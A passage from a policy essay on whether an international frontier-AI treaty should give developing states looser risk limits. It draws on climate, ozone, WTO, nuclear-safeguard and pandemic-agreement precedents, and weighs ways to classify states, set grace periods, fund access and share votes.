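Türkiye had the reverse problem. It belonged to the OECD in 1992, so it started on both lists, although it was much poorer than most other members. It joined the convention only in 2004, after governments had agreed to remove it from Annex II, which freed it from the duty to pay. But it is still in Annex I, and Badanova (2025), a specialist in climate law, notes that the Green Climate Fund currently serves only states outside that annex. Türkiye therefore cannot get the fund's money, while Qatar, which is far richer, is formally eligible.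 Badanova cites the Turkish case as evidence that amending the lists is highly political.

### China, the Gulf and self-declared status

The WTO has no list of developing countries. Its agreements do not define the term, so members declare their own status, as Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country in the WTO*. About 150 provisions give developing members special rights, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*.

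On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that China, as a "responsible major developing country", would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, according to China Daily's *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the decision removed a point of contention with the United States that had held up agreement on WTO reform.

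China's promise was a limited concession. Lenk notes that China remains a developing member and keeps its existing terms, including transition periods already negotiated. Those terms were never especially generous, because China had to accept stricter conditions than most developing countries when it joined. The promise also covers only the WTO. Three months later, Iraq still spoke for "the Group of 77 and China" when it asked for CBDR in digital cooperation.

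Still, the announcement separates developing-country status from its privileges. China could go on calling itself a developing country and accept the same AI limit as the United States, but a rule of self-declaration would not oblige it to. Trade negotiators can tolerate this because a member that dislikes another's claim can withhold its own concessions. But a state that declared itself developing under an AI treaty would be choosing how much danger to impose on everyone else.

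Blumenthal (2023), in *The Common but Differentiated Responsibilities Principle*, concluded that the principle had helped China delay climate commitments such as phasing out fossil fuels, but that China had taken on more leadership since the Paris Agreement. In frontier AI, a delay of a few years would span several generations of models.

The Gulf states have an even weaker claim to a looser limit. The UNFCCC (2025) lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia, like Singapore, as still negotiating on climate with the Group of 77 and China. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive countries for building AI data centres. Its model suggests companies care more about how soon a site can start running than about energy prices or tax breaks. The UAE therefore has little need for a looser risk limit to attract data centres.

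### Four ways to measure a state

A treaty could classify states by a measurable criterion instead of using a fixed list or letting states classify themselves. The obvious criteria are income per person, past contribution to AI risk, current AI capability and possession of large-scale compute.

Income is the easiest criterion to look up. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current high-income threshold as $14,375 per person a year. China's figure is $14,230, according to Human Progress, so China falls $145 short of the high-income group.

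Nobody can measure past contribution to risk directly, so the computing power used to train frontier models has to serve as a proxy. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in a database of notable models. The totals exclude models with no compute estimate in the database.

The best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in capability in March 2026, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026). American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies produced 30, double their 2024 total (The Next Web, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes both countries as far ahead of all others.

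The same page gives the two countries' shares of the AI computing power installed since 2022. For the others, the best guide is what companies and governments have announced. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists gigawatt-scale projects in several countries, including a 5-gigawatt project in the UAE and three in India that total 5 gigawatts.

| State | Income group | Past frontier training compute | Present capability | Large-scale compute |
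|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Nearly all, together with China | Best models | 72% of world total since 2022 |
| China | Upper-middle, $145 below high | Nearly all, together with the United States | Close behind | About 10% of world total since 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | High | Very little | Far behind | 5 GW announced, 0.2 GW built at the main site |
| India | Lower-middle | Very little | Far behind | 5 GW announced |
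| Kenya | Lower-middle | Little or none | Far behind | No gigawatt-scale project listed |

An income test that counted only high-income states as developed would put the UAE under the strict limit and China under the looser one. Tests based on past contribution or present capability would reverse this. A compute test would put China under the strict limit now, and probably the UAE and India once they had built the capacity they have announced. Only the United States and Kenya would keep the same classification under all four tests.

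Income is a reasonable measure of need and ability to pay, but not of how dangerous a project is. A lower-middle-income country with 1.4 billion people can afford a very large data centre.

For AI, a test of past contribution would soon measure much the same thing as a test of present compute, even though it seems the closest to the spirit of climate law. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold every year since 2022. If the amount used grows at the same rate, the latest year accounts for about 70% of all the computing power ever used (1 − 1/3.3), and the latest two years for 91%. A newcomer that matched the leaders' computing power for two years would therefore have nearly as large an AI record as they do, whereas a country's carbon record takes generations to build up.

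Compute is harder to assign to a state than the table suggests. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of firms headquartered in a country from the activities on its territory. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while the country's territory hosts four. They warn that neither connection proves government control. The planned Stargate cluster near Abu Dhabi would count as Emirati by location, although its best-known user would be OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power.

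Smuggling also makes official figures less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the country's total. A state could be well above a compute threshold even if its customs records placed it below.

Measuring per person, as Desai suggests, would not help. It makes sense for emissions because governments can divide the remaining carbon budget among the world's people. The UAE and India have announced the same amount of AI power, but the UAE has about 11 million people, so its per-person figure is more than 100 times India's. But a given training run would be equally dangerous in either country.

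### Moving from one class to another

Whichever test governments chose, some states would eventually move between the developing and developed categories. Badanova describes three ways a state's category could change under the climate treaties. Governments could amend a list, the state could reclassify itself, or its status could change automatically with its circumstances.

In the climate proceedings at the International Court of Justice, Argentina argued for keeping the 1992 categories. South Africa thought more countries might come to identify as developed, and Japan argued that the differences between states could evolve. The Court held that a state's status "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. As Badanova points out, the Court did not say who should assess those circumstances or how, so a state that has grown rich can still dispute that its status has changed.

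Automatic thresholds would settle such disputes, but a country can cross one because its statistics were revised, without any change in how well it can supervise an AI laboratory. In July 2026 Togo moved from the low-income to the lower-middle-income group mainly because a census had reduced its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person. Jordan moved up a group after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought.

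China may be the next country to cross the high-income threshold. Zhou and Ouyang (2026), in *High-income status seen around corner*, quote a Chinese state economist who expects this within one to two years. If the threshold rises by about 3% next year, as it did this year, China's income per person would need to grow by a little over 4% in dollar terms to cross it.

Suppose China were reclassified as a high-income country on 1 July 2027 and the AI limit depended on income. A Chinese training run with a 1 in 1,000 risk would be legal on 30 June and illegal the next day, which would give the developer a strong incentive to rush a dangerous project. Governments could allow a transition of, say, three years, but then a rich state with some of the world's best models would keep its looser limit until 2030.

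A compute threshold has a different weakness, because the figures behind it could quickly go out of date. If officials classified states each July using the previous year's figures, as the World Bank does with income, a country whose computing power grew at the global average rate could have more than three times the recorded amount by the time its new classification took effect.

States can also drop to a lower income class, so a country whose economy collapsed might regain the right to run riskier projects just as its government was losing the money and staff to oversee them. The World Bank also leaves some countries unclassified. It did not classify Venezuela for several years because it lacked recent data, and Ethiopia had no classification in 2024. A treaty would need a default for unclassified countries, presumably the strict limit.

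### Duties that follow the system

Stauffacher's proposal to base safety obligations on what a system can do would avoid most of the difficulty of deciding which states count as developing, because the limit would not depend on a country's class. A Kenyan developer whose model crossed the threshold would have the same duties as one in California, regardless of the latest census. China's laboratories would already be bound, but the Chinese government could still call China a developing country, which may make such a rule easier to negotiate.

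A rule about systems removes the argument over which countries are developing, but some government would still have to enforce the duties, and Kenya would still need inspectors. Liu and Turobov's warning also applies, since a state that hosts a company's headquarters or data centres does not necessarily control the company.

The more serious complaint is that a rule based only on systems discards historical responsibility, which is central to CBDR. It would treat India's first frontier laboratory in 2030 the same as an American laboratory that had been taking risks and keeping the profits for a decade.

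The complaint has little practical effect at present. The United States and China are responsible for nearly all past frontier training and have the strongest systems, so duties on systems fall mostly on the same two states. That could change if, for example, an American company left the field in 2029. It would have no duties for new systems, even if people were still misusing models it had released years before. A rule about systems would also raise no money for Malawi, whose people have been exposed to the risk all along.

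A treaty could instead base each country's payments on its history and wealth, while holding every laboratory to the same risk limit. Governments would still argue about which countries belonged in which class, but misclassifying a country would do less damage. If a treaty wrongly excused the UAE from paying, Norway might have to contribute a little more, whereas wrongly giving the UAE a looser risk limit would put people in Norway, Malawi and everywhere else in more danger.

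## One ceiling with different timing, help and duties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, holds rich and poor countries to the same final limits, but rich countries had to meet them first and paid poor countries to follow. An AI treaty could copy the payments fairly safely, but giving poor countries extra time would be much riskier unless governments changed what the time was for.

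### How the ozone treaty divides the burden

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere wherever people release them. The final limit was zero for every country, apart from a few exempted uses. Developed countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year got a ten-year grace period. Governments later turned this into a separate timetable, with a freeze in 1999, a 50% cut by 2005 and a complete phase-out by 2010, 14 years after the deadline for developed countries.

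The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of switching. A refrigerator factory can claim for converting its production line to a new coolant, but not for building the factory. Every three years an expert panel estimates how much developing countries need, and governments then negotiate a budget. The first budget listed by the Fund was $160 million for 1991–93. The listed budgets through 2023 total about $5.3 billion, though this counts some money twice because unspent funds carry over. The 2024–26 budget was just under $1 billion and the largest ever, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35*.

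This money helped countries phase out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, a figure from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. But even this fund is shrinking. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat records contributions of $175.2 million a year for the previous three years, or $525.6 million in total, so new money will fall by nearly a third. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the budget fell short of what countries need.

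Since 2016 the treaty has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024. India, Pakistan and the Gulf states, among others, have until 2028, so the latest deadline applies to some very rich countries. Almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and the fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million per country.

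Compliance has not been perfect. A year earlier, the environmental campaign group EIA (2025) counted 14 of 122 countries that had reported using more HFCs than their baselines, eight of which already had an approved plan. Because warming depends on total emissions, a treaty on HFCs can succeed while about one country in nine exceeds its baseline, but a treaty on AI catastrophe might fail after a single serious breach.

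### CFC-11 after the deadline

The best-known breach of the ozone treaty came after the grace period had ended. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. The increase was around 13,000 tonnes a year, even though countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 40–60% of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their earlier level.

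The episode is more relevant to checking compliance than to giving countries extra time. China had accepted a limit of zero and received money to meet it, but some producers there apparently ignored the limit. Scientists found out because the gas stays in the air for about half a century and nearby stations could measure it. They still took about six years to notice the rise and another year to locate much of the source.

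A secret training run gives off no such gas. Inspectors would have to look for its chips and electricity use, and detecting it six years late would be useless if the run had gone wrong. Monitoring is difficult even when there is a gas to measure. Atmospheric measurements indicate higher emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries report. In November, governments responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data.

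### What a grace period could cover

Extra time was tolerable for CFCs because the damage builds up slowly and can be reversed. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Developed countries also used most of the CFCs, so total use could fall quickly even though poorer countries had longer to comply.

A defender of an AI grace period could likewise argue that exempting poor countries for ten years would add almost no risk at first, because hardly any of them can carry out a frontier run today. But the exemption would matter as soon as a country became able to carry out such a run, or a foreign company moved there to do one.

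Suppose the ceiling is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and a newcomer may run one project at 1 in 500 a year for its first ten years. The chance of a catastrophe in that decade is about 2%. A project at the ceiling would take 200 years to create the same risk. The newcomer could not make up for this by behaving perfectly from the eleventh year onward, because that would not undo a catastrophe in the third year. Ten years is also a long time in AI. In December 2016, OpenAI had not yet trained its first GPT model.

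Governments could still allow extra time for duties whose delay doesn't endanger anyone abroad. A poor state might get five years to pass a law, hire inspectors and begin routine reporting, on condition that nobody starts a run above the threshold there in the meantime. A developer that wanted to start earlier could ask for foreign inspectors. The state would lose some investment and the treaty organisation would have to provide some staff, but the limit would stay the same.

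The 0.3-kilogram rule, under which a country qualified only while it used little, suggests how to end such a grace period safely. An AI treaty could withdraw the extra time once anyone in the country trained a model with a tenth of the compute that triggers full duties. If the country's largest training run grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the world's AI capacity has been growing, it would take almost two years to grow tenfold. That may be enough time to set up an inspectorate, unless someone suddenly rents a much larger data centre.

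### A narrow core with access attached

In July 2026 the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published Stauffacher's three-layer design for a treaty that would bind all countries on extreme risks and leave them free to decide almost everything else.

The binding core covers loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Technical cooperation is voluntary, including shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents. Governments decide everything else themselves, such as which AI tools hospitals may use, how data is stored and which industries to subsidise. This division roughly matches the distinction between harms that cross borders and harms that stay within one country, so it suits AI better than a single rulebook for everything.

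Stauffacher includes access to AI in the same bargain because he thinks most countries will reject a binding rule if the states that already have the technology appear to be keeping it from others. He wants rich countries and development banks to help others adapt open models to their own languages, share regional computing centres and pay for open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published the weights, the data and the training methods. He also wants donors to finance electricity, connections and skills as well as chips, since donated hardware is useless without power or engineers. He does not estimate what this would cost.

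Governments can all agree to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree about a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. This weakens Stauffacher's argument that the core would not meaningfully hold back any country's development, because it only asks countries to avoid outcomes that would ruin everyone's. He defines which systems the core would cover in much more detail than how much risk their developers could take, so his design still needs a ceiling on that risk.

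The design does not give poor states a looser limit, but its compute threshold would weaken for everyone as training methods improved. If training became three times as efficient each year, then in two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ today. A threshold left at the bottom of his proposed range would then be equivalent to one near the top today. He recommends that the UN's scientific panel review the threshold on a fixed schedule, which would work only if governments acted on the reviews. A model that became dangerous with little compute should arguably be covered even if it fell below the threshold.

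### Other ways to share the benefits

Other proposals differ mainly in how tightly they tie benefits to restraint, and in who does the tying.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a single agency, which could grow gradually, to both monitor frontier AI and share its benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Governments have more reason to admit inspectors from an agency that also offers them benefits, but an agency that promotes a technology may be reluctant to punish the countries using it. Critics object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. The paper replies that training a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and energy. This is a good reply about training, but it helps little once someone has copied the finished model.

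The World Internet Conference experts want developing countries to get training and resources, modeled on the World Health Organization's capacity-building and the WTO's technical assistance. Neither involves looser safety standards for poor countries.

Benefits can also be an inducement. Scholefield and colleagues describe sharing AI resources as a way to bring in states behind the frontier. They also report a suggestion by Claire Dennis and co-authors that leading states might like the arrangement because it could increase their share of the world market. That motive makes the offer more believable, since companies often give away a product to win customers. It also makes the offer less generous, because a ministry that builds its clinics around a free American model may find it hard to leave when the price goes up.

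A plan by the researcher Robert Trager and co-authors relies on trade restrictions instead. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that NATO members and China would sign first and then press other states to join. Both plans could produce a uniform ceiling at less cost to rich countries than paying for access, but they would also give poor countries much more reason to see the ceiling as a rule made by others.

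Giving a state money for clinics or access to a tested model does little to help it exceed the ceiling, but giving it computing power might. Suppose a regional centre has 5,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One user running all of them would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 230 days. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including buildings and cables, the centre would cost $200 million, so a group of rich countries could afford several. The centre's managers should log large jobs and refuse any single run that approaches the threshold. They would probably notice if one customer used every chip for seven months, because hundreds of hospitals and universities would be sharing the centre.

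Remote access would avoid this problem but leave countries exposed to trouble elsewhere. Stauffacher points out that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that were not involved in the war.

### Shared tests and lighter reports

Governments could fund shared laboratories that test any model for free, wherever its developer is based, to spare small developers the fixed cost of safety testing. A Kenyan company would then face the same test as a Californian one without having to hire its own biological weapons specialists.

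Medicine offers a partial model. The Pandemic Agreement, adopted by member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), encourages "regulatory reliance", in which one country's regulator uses another's assessment of a drug or vaccine. Stauffacher similarly wants states to recognise each other's AI assessments. Sharing assessments saves money, but if every regulator relies on the same laboratory, they will all miss whatever that laboratory misses. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in ten. A second, independent test with the same failure rate would cut the misses to one in a hundred, which would be worth paying for when testing the few most capable models.

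Mutual recognition could also weaken the limit if developers were free to choose their tester. A laboratory that depended on their fees might become known for passing models, much as some ship registers compete for owners. A common fund should pay the laboratories, and someone other than the developer should choose the tester.

Reporting duties are easier to vary between states. A state with no frontier developer has no training runs to describe, so it would make little sense to require the same hundred-page report from Malawi as from the United States. Such a state might only need to file a short annual declaration that lists its large data centres and imports of advanced chips and confirms that no developer is near the threshold.

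Nuclear safeguards already include a version of this. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection. In 2005 the IAEA's governing board concluded that the original version was a weakness, because inspectors had hardly any way to check whether a state still qualified. The revised version requires a state to make an initial report, accept inspections and give notice once it decides to build a nuclear facility. Saudi Arabia kept the older version while it was building its first research reactor, and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

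Lighter reports therefore need a trigger and a right to check. Lighter reporting should not apply to serious incidents, which every state should report at once. The World Internet Conference experts suggest the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a model for AI. Its central duty is the same for every state, but states with reactors are far more likely to have to act on it. A poor state could accept the same duty for AI at almost no cost.

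### Why earlier duties for leading states are different

The leading states could also accept stricter duties than the common ceiling requires, or the same duties sooner. Two years before anyone else, their developers might have to keep models in secure facilities, pay for independent tests and prove that they can stop a run quickly.

This is still unequal treatment, but it can lower the total risk instead of raising it. Suppose there are ten independent projects, six of them in leading states, and each has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. If those six halve their risk and the other four change nothing, the total falls from 10 in 100,000 to 7 in 100,000. People in Peru are safer, and no state has gained permission to endanger them more. If all ten projects share the same flaw, the four unchanged projects keep the total at 1 in 100,000. The extra effort may then achieve nothing, but it does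 no harm.

The benefit disappears if governments raise the other four limits because the six have fallen. They would then be dividing a risk budget again, and everyone would depend on the offset being real. The common ceiling should therefore stay where it would have been without the leaders' extra duties.

Giving leaders earlier duties also matches the order in which the danger arises, because a rule tied to a hazardous capability applies to the leading laboratories first. A fixed date for all countries would either come too late for the leaders or make followers prepare for models they were years away from building. Followers could also use safety methods that the leaders had already paid to develop, if the leaders shared them.

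The leading states would bear the burdens, including slower releases and the fear that rivals would catch up. The United States would be very unlikely to accept stricter duties unless China did too, so the two would probably have to start together. Their companies would have a new reason to move abroad, unless the stricter duties still applied to them there. A permanently lower cap on their models' capability would let other countries overtake them. Stricter security and testing would create the same problem to a lesser degree.

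*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes that NATO members and China sign first, so the leading states would take on duties before the rest. But NATO membership is a poor guide to which states lead in AI, since it includes Albania and excludes the UAE.

### What happened to promised climate money

A poor state that gave up a training run for money would rely on payments it could not force anyone to make, and experience with climate finance gives it good reason to worry about whether they would arrive.

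In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They reached that figure two years late, in 2022. At COP29, the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku, the Group of 77 and China asked for $1.3 trillion a year by 2030 and got a promise of $300 billion a year by 2035. Völkerrechtsblog's *Finance after COP29* (2025) argues that rich countries increasingly see climate finance as a shared political aspiration, while developing countries see it as a legal duty. That difference matters as much as the size of the promise to a finance minister planning a budget.

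The official totals may also overstate what donors have paid. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, used statistical methods and AI tools to match promises with records of payments. They found that developed countries paid $60.4 billion in 2024, compared with the $101.6 billion of public climate finance in official statistics. Some of the difference may arise because donors often pay for a project over several years. But 64% of the money that donor countries provided directly that year came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to.

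The trend in 2026 is worse. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that public pledges have fallen by more than 70%. Wettengel (2026) reports in *Germany misses international climate finance target amid budget cuts* that Germany provided €4.7 billion in 2025, short of its own target of at least €6 billion. Germany had exceeded €6 billion the year before, which shows that even a reliable donor can fall short within a year.

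At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, Guterres warned that even tripling the money for adapting to climate change would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026). Governments left a proposed $120 billion adaptation target undecided, Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. The conference did produce agreements on technology and on help for the poorest countries' adaptation plans. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) points to these agreements, though Simon Stiell heads the UN's climate secretariat and so has reason to stress the conference's successes.

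The ozone fund has done much better than this. Its payments cover specific conversions with a known cost, and the treaty sets each donor's share. The treaty also gives developing countries some leverage. If the promised money or technology doesn't arrive, a developing country can notify the other parties that it can't meet its limits, and it is protected from non-compliance proceedings while they decide what to do.

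An AI treaty should not copy that last rule, because a donor's failure to pay would then become a reason to let a dangerous project go ahead. It should penalize the donor instead, for instance by forbidding a leading state's companies to start a run above the threshold until they had paid their contribution to the fund. If those companies carried out 20 such runs a year at an average cost of $1 billion, a 5% charge would raise $1 billion a year, at least six times the ozone fund's average annual budget up to 2023.

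Companies would argue about how much they owe. Under the WHO's influenza framework, companies that use shared virus samples are supposed to pay half its running costs. Halabi and Gostin, in *The New WHO Pandemic Treaty and Global Health Governance*, write that the WHO has struggled to collect the money and that companies often dispute their share. A fixed charge due before a training run begins would leave less to dispute, though companies might still understate what the run would cost.

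### How CBDR faded from the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's Pandemic Agreement is a closer parallel to AI than climate finance, because an outbreak in one country can also endanger everyone. CBDR was one of the agreement's principles early in the talks. Down To Earth's *WHO publishes zero-draft of pandemic treaty* notes that India had proposed the same principle for the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on outbreaks.

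The wording weakened as the talks went on. *Thematic Text Comparison* (Azzariti and Morich, 2023) sets out the two middle versions side by side, and WHO (2025) published the final one.

| Text | Treatment of unequal responsibility |
|---|---|
| February 2023 draft | Lists CBDR as a principle. States with more resources should carry more responsibility. |
| June 2023 draft | Offers three options: CBDR, "common responsibilities and different capabilities", or no such principle. |
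| October 2023 draft | Recognises "different levels of capacity". Countries in need require support, within available means. |
| Agreement of May 2025 | Recognises different capacities and capabilities as part of a principle of solidarity. |

Negotiators kept the observation that countries have different means but dropped the principle that better-equipped countries therefore owe more. Developing countries still got promises of cooperation and technical support, but they lost the wording that would have helped them most in a later argument over who should pay.

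The final text also shows how a flexible duty can loosen a common standard. Each country must strengthen its plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, but only "subject to the availability of resources". That is reasonable for a health ministry that can't afford more laboratories. If negotiators attached the same words to an AI ceiling, a state could say that it lacked the resources to comply, and its limit would be looser in practice even though the written ceiling hadn't changed.

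Governments postponed the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement. Poor countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines and medicines that companies made from them. Halabi and Gostin want CBDR to return in this part of the agreement, with heavier duties for governments that host the companies. The annex on this exchange was due in May 2026, but countries now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

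The agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is adopted. This protects poor countries from taking on obligations while the benefits remain vague, which many of them think happened under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it also means the agreement is still not in force two years after its adoption. An AI treaty that tied its ceiling to a full agreement on access could be delayed as long, and in that time the leading models might advance by several generations. Governments could instead adopt the ceiling with a modest first payment already in the fund, and make the ceiling's renewal depend on the rest of the deal.

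### Help without a vote

Even prompt and generous help would not answer the objection that poor states have to live under a limit chosen by others. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling and then paid Malawi to accept it, Malawi would still have no say over the danger to its own people. It might think the ceiling too strict, because its patients need better medicine, or too loose, because it would share the risk and get little of the profit.

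This is worse when a state can't do without aid, because a government that depends on donated computing power will hesitate to criticise the donor's safety record. Stauffacher wants rich countries to fund a seat for developing countries in the negotiations, which would at least let their experts take part. But he leaves the review of the threshold to the scientific panel. Scientists can judge whether a model could help someone make a virus, but they have no special authority to decide what chance of catastrophe people in a country like Malawi should accept.

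The ozone treaty gives developing countries a share of control over both its funding and its limits. They hold half the seats on the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, and Argentina chaired it in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If governments cannot reach consensus on tightening the limits for a chemical the treaty already covers, they need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The tighter limits then bind every party, including those that voted against them.

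A similar rule for AI would let either group block an increase in the ceiling. The leading states could not raise it on their own just because their companies had a profitable model ready, and the rest could not raise it over the objections of the states that would have to pay for more testing. Emergency reductions would need a faster procedure, since a group with a dangerous project to protect could otherwise block those too. Persuading the leading states to join would be the hardest part, because they would be giving countries with no frontier laboratories the power to stop their companies. Halabi and Gostin complain that the body overseeing the Pandemic Agreement cannot compel any government to act. Without that power, a vote in a similar body for AI would give Malawi very little control over a laboratory in California.
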